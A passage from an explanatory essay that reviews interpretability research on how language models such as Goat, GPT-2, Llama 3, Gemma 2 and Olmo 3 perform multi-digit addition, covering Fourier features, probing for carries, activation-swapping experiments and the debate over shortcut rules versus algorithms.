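Before any fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B got 95.5% of two-digit sums right, 69.3% of five-digit sums and 0.8% of 11-digit sums. If the first LLaMA was similar, fine-tuning raised Goat's accuracy on 16-digit sums from almost zero to 97.6%. Much of that improvement could have come from keeping the digits aligned. But the one-column rule alone would get only about 46% of those sums right, so fine-tuning must at least have taught Goat to use columns further away than the pretrained heads do.

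What it could build on is clearer from *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers from 0 to 260, each a single token, and it got 99.74% of the test sums right. As in the helix account, the model represents numbers partly as waves. Slow waves give the rough size of the answer, and fast ones give its remainder on division by 2, 5 or 10. The researchers filtered out one kind or the other and measured accuracy again:

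| Removed waves | From attention | From feed-forward networks | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (rough size) | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| Fast (remainders) | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

The errors match these roles. Without the slow waves in the feed-forward networks, the last digit was usually right but the answer was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without the fast waves in attention, the answer was off by less than 6. The model seems to find an approximate answer first, since between layers 20 and 30 its prediction is often within 10 of the correct answer but seldom exact.

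Zhou, Fu and colleagues take this gradual approach to the answer as evidence against recall, because a stored answer should appear all at once. It is weaker evidence against case-based answering, because combining the answers to similar training sums would also give an approximate answer first. They trained on a random 80% of all pairs, so most test sums had close neighbours in training. The exact last digit is harder to explain by combining neighbours, since the nearest sums mostly end in other digits.

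The fast waves come from pretraining. The same network trained only on addition, from random weights, had none and reached 94.44% accuracy, often missing the answer by one. Pretraining made a larger difference in the smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. It reached 53.95% from random weights, but 100% with all five random seeds when the researchers gave it the pretrained representations of the number tokens and kept those fixed. The remaining layers started from random weights, so they learned to add from the training sums, but the representations they used already encoded properties of the numbers.

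Goat can't have gained as much as GPT-2 from learning what number tokens mean during pretraining. It is built on LLaMA, which has only ten digit tokens, and a network can learn what those mean from very few sums. GPT-2 has hundreds of number tokens to learn. Pretraining must help in other ways too, because Nogueira and colleagues' pretrained T5 needed far fewer examples than one trained from scratch, even when numbers were split into separate digits.

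Liu and Low's training method also limits what fine-tuning can have taught Goat. They adapted four matrices in each layer, all in the attention heads, and did not change the weights of the feed-forward networks, where most of these studies locate the calculation of the digits. Fine-tuning could change what information reached those networks and how their output was used, but any arithmetic in their weights came from pretraining. It seems likely that Goat inherited much of its ability to add single digits, and that fine-tuning mainly taught it to bring the right digits and carries together over long distances.

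### Carries that can be read but not changed

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on Llama 3 8B Instruct as it added three-digit numbers. By layer 19 of 32, the probes could detect the carries in all three columns with nearly 100% accuracy. The correct answer became the model's top choice only between layers 23 and 31. Yan concludes that the model computes the sum rather than recalling it. Finding the carries before the answer fits that conclusion, but these measurements don't test whether changing a carry would change the answer.

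A probe may be able to read a carry from the model's activations even if the carry plays no part in the answer. The probe could be working out the carry itself. In 147 + 255, the activations may contain the digits 7 and 5 but not the carry, and a probe with enough training could learn that 7 and 5 make more than 9. Or the model may work out the carry but not use it.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on three-digit sums, chosen so that the model got the first digit of the answer right in half of them and wrong in the other half. Probes in the later layers could read the correct digit more than 90% of the time, so in many cases it was readable even though the model wrote a wrong one.

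Sun and colleagues checked whether the probes were doing the addition themselves by looking at an early layer, where other probes could already read the operands' digits with 88% to 100% accuracy. The probes couldn't read the correct first digit of the sum there, although they should have been able to if they could add. The researchers suggest that in later layers the probes refine partial, noisy information that the model itself fails to decode fully, rather than reading a clean copy of the answer.

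#### Dalton's attempts to change a carry

Dalton tried to control the carries in Olmo 3 7B, comparing the version after supervised fine-tuning with the final one. Probes at the end of the question read the carry into a column with 71% accuracy in the earlier version and 74% in the final one. Always guessing the more common case would give 57%. The later training stages therefore hardly changed how well probes could read the carries.

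These figures are far below Yan's. Dalton's probes had at most 192 sums to learn from, which is few for activity described by 4,096 numbers, and the sums had up to six digits. The prompt also asked for written steps, so the model did not have to compute the carries before it began writing.

Dalton then used pairs of four-digit sums in which a different carry enters one column, chosen so that switching the carry should change that column's answer digit by one and leave the other digits alone. Dalton swapped activity between the two sums in each pair at the point in the model's written working just before it calculated the column. Distributed alignment search, a method that learns which part of the activity to swap, was trained on 1,024 pairs. On 64 new pairs, it produced the predicted answer once for the fine-tuned version (1.6%) and eight times for the final version (12.5%). Direct activation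 patching never produced it. Pushing the activity along the direction the probes had found had no more effect than pushing it in a random direction.

Dalton does not reject the idea that the model adds by columns, although this result seems to count against it. The carry may be spread over more tokens and layers than the swap covered, or take a form the method can't capture. The model may also divide the computation in a way that has no separate carry.

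The written working makes the first of these explanations particularly plausible. Once a model has written that the tens make 12, it can read the carry from its own text, whatever a researcher does to the activity a few tokens later. Another of Dalton's experiments, which hid statements by preventing the final version from looking back at them, fits this explanation. Hiding the statement where the model applies a carry disrupted its work hardly more than hiding a random statement. Hiding the statement before it as well, where the carry arises, disrupted the work significantly more than hiding a random pair.

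Wang and colleagues did switch a carry on and off, but in an easier setting. Their models answered directly, so they had no written carry to use instead, and the clear effects were limited to carries from the next column. They also counted any rise in the probability of the right digit, while Dalton required the complete predicted answer. If they had studied only carries from further away, they would have found almost nothing either, even though their models handle carries from the next column.

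### Can a set of shortcut rules be a procedure?

Nikankin and colleagues present shortcut rules as an alternative to an algorithm, somewhere between an algorithm and memorisation. Deng and colleagues separate shortcuts from algorithms more sharply, arguing from experiments on multiplication that models learn a hierarchy of symbolic shortcuts and not the algorithm. But the school method of addition also relies on memorised digit sums, so finding memorised rules in a model doesn't show whether it follows a procedure.

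Some of the accounts may describe the same neurons. Baeumel and colleagues examined the most selective neurons in their digit groups and found patterns like those Nikankin and colleagues reported. A neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and one that responds to even results belonged to the units group. If the accounts do overlap, a "shortcut" about the size of the result would be part of how the model computes its first digit. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study looked at just the top 20 neurons per group and layer and judged the patterns by eye. Waves with a period of 10 could likewise be another description of neurons that respond to a last digit.

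The rules work if they cover every case and combine correctly. For two-digit numbers, a rule that the result lies between 90 and 99 and a rule that it ends in 5 together give 95 as reliably as column addition does, provided the first rule accounts for the carry. Rules about the size of the whole result are impractical for 16-digit numbers because there are far too many ranges to learn. The model then needs rules for single columns and a way to find which column decides each carry.

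The pretrained models of Wang and colleagues have the column rules and can reliably use the next column, but can do little else. Fine-tuning taught Gemma 2 and Llama 2 to find the deciding column when it is farther away, but this method still failed on chains longer than any in training. Neither the pretrained nor the fine-tuned models look up their answers to long sums or have a method that works for every sum they can read.
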